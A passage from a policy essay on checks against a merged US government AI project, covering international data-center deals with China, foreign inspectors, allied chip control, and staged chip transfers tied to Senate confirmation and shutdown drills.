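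Kokotajlo would also involve rival countries. He told 80,000 Hours that under a deal, the United States could build new data centers in Mongolia and China could build them in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the other's new data centers without attacking the other's territory. This would restrain an American project even if its leaders ignored every American institution, but it requires a deal with China first.

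Foreign inspectors could reveal that a project was breaking its charter, but they could not stop it. Belfield thinks an allied partnership would suit inspections because its members would already have to tell each other when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. The project could share some of this with China, along with edited risk assessments. The project's leaders could expel the inspectors, but everyone would then know that something had changed.

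Forethought observes that other countries could threaten a government that was becoming too powerful with war, or withhold chip-making equipment from it, but that this would be less likely to work against an allied project whose members controlled the whole chip supply. The main outside check would then depend on the allies' willingness to oppose a project they partly owned.

The best time to set the rules is before the merger. At that point the companies still control their models and staff, so they can refuse to cooperate without a proper charter, and Congress has not yet funded the project. A law could transfer the labs' chips in stages. The project would receive the first group only after the Senate confirmed the Board, and the next only after the project passed an emergency shutdown drill and started its alignment reserve.

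A government that merged the labs in a crisis, as in *AI 2027*, would not have time to negotiate these rules, so Congress would have to pass them in advance. But a president who wanted to race could also use a law that allowed a merger, and might keep the merger if courts struck down the restrictions. Congress could guard against this by having the power to merge the labs lapse if the Board lost its authority.
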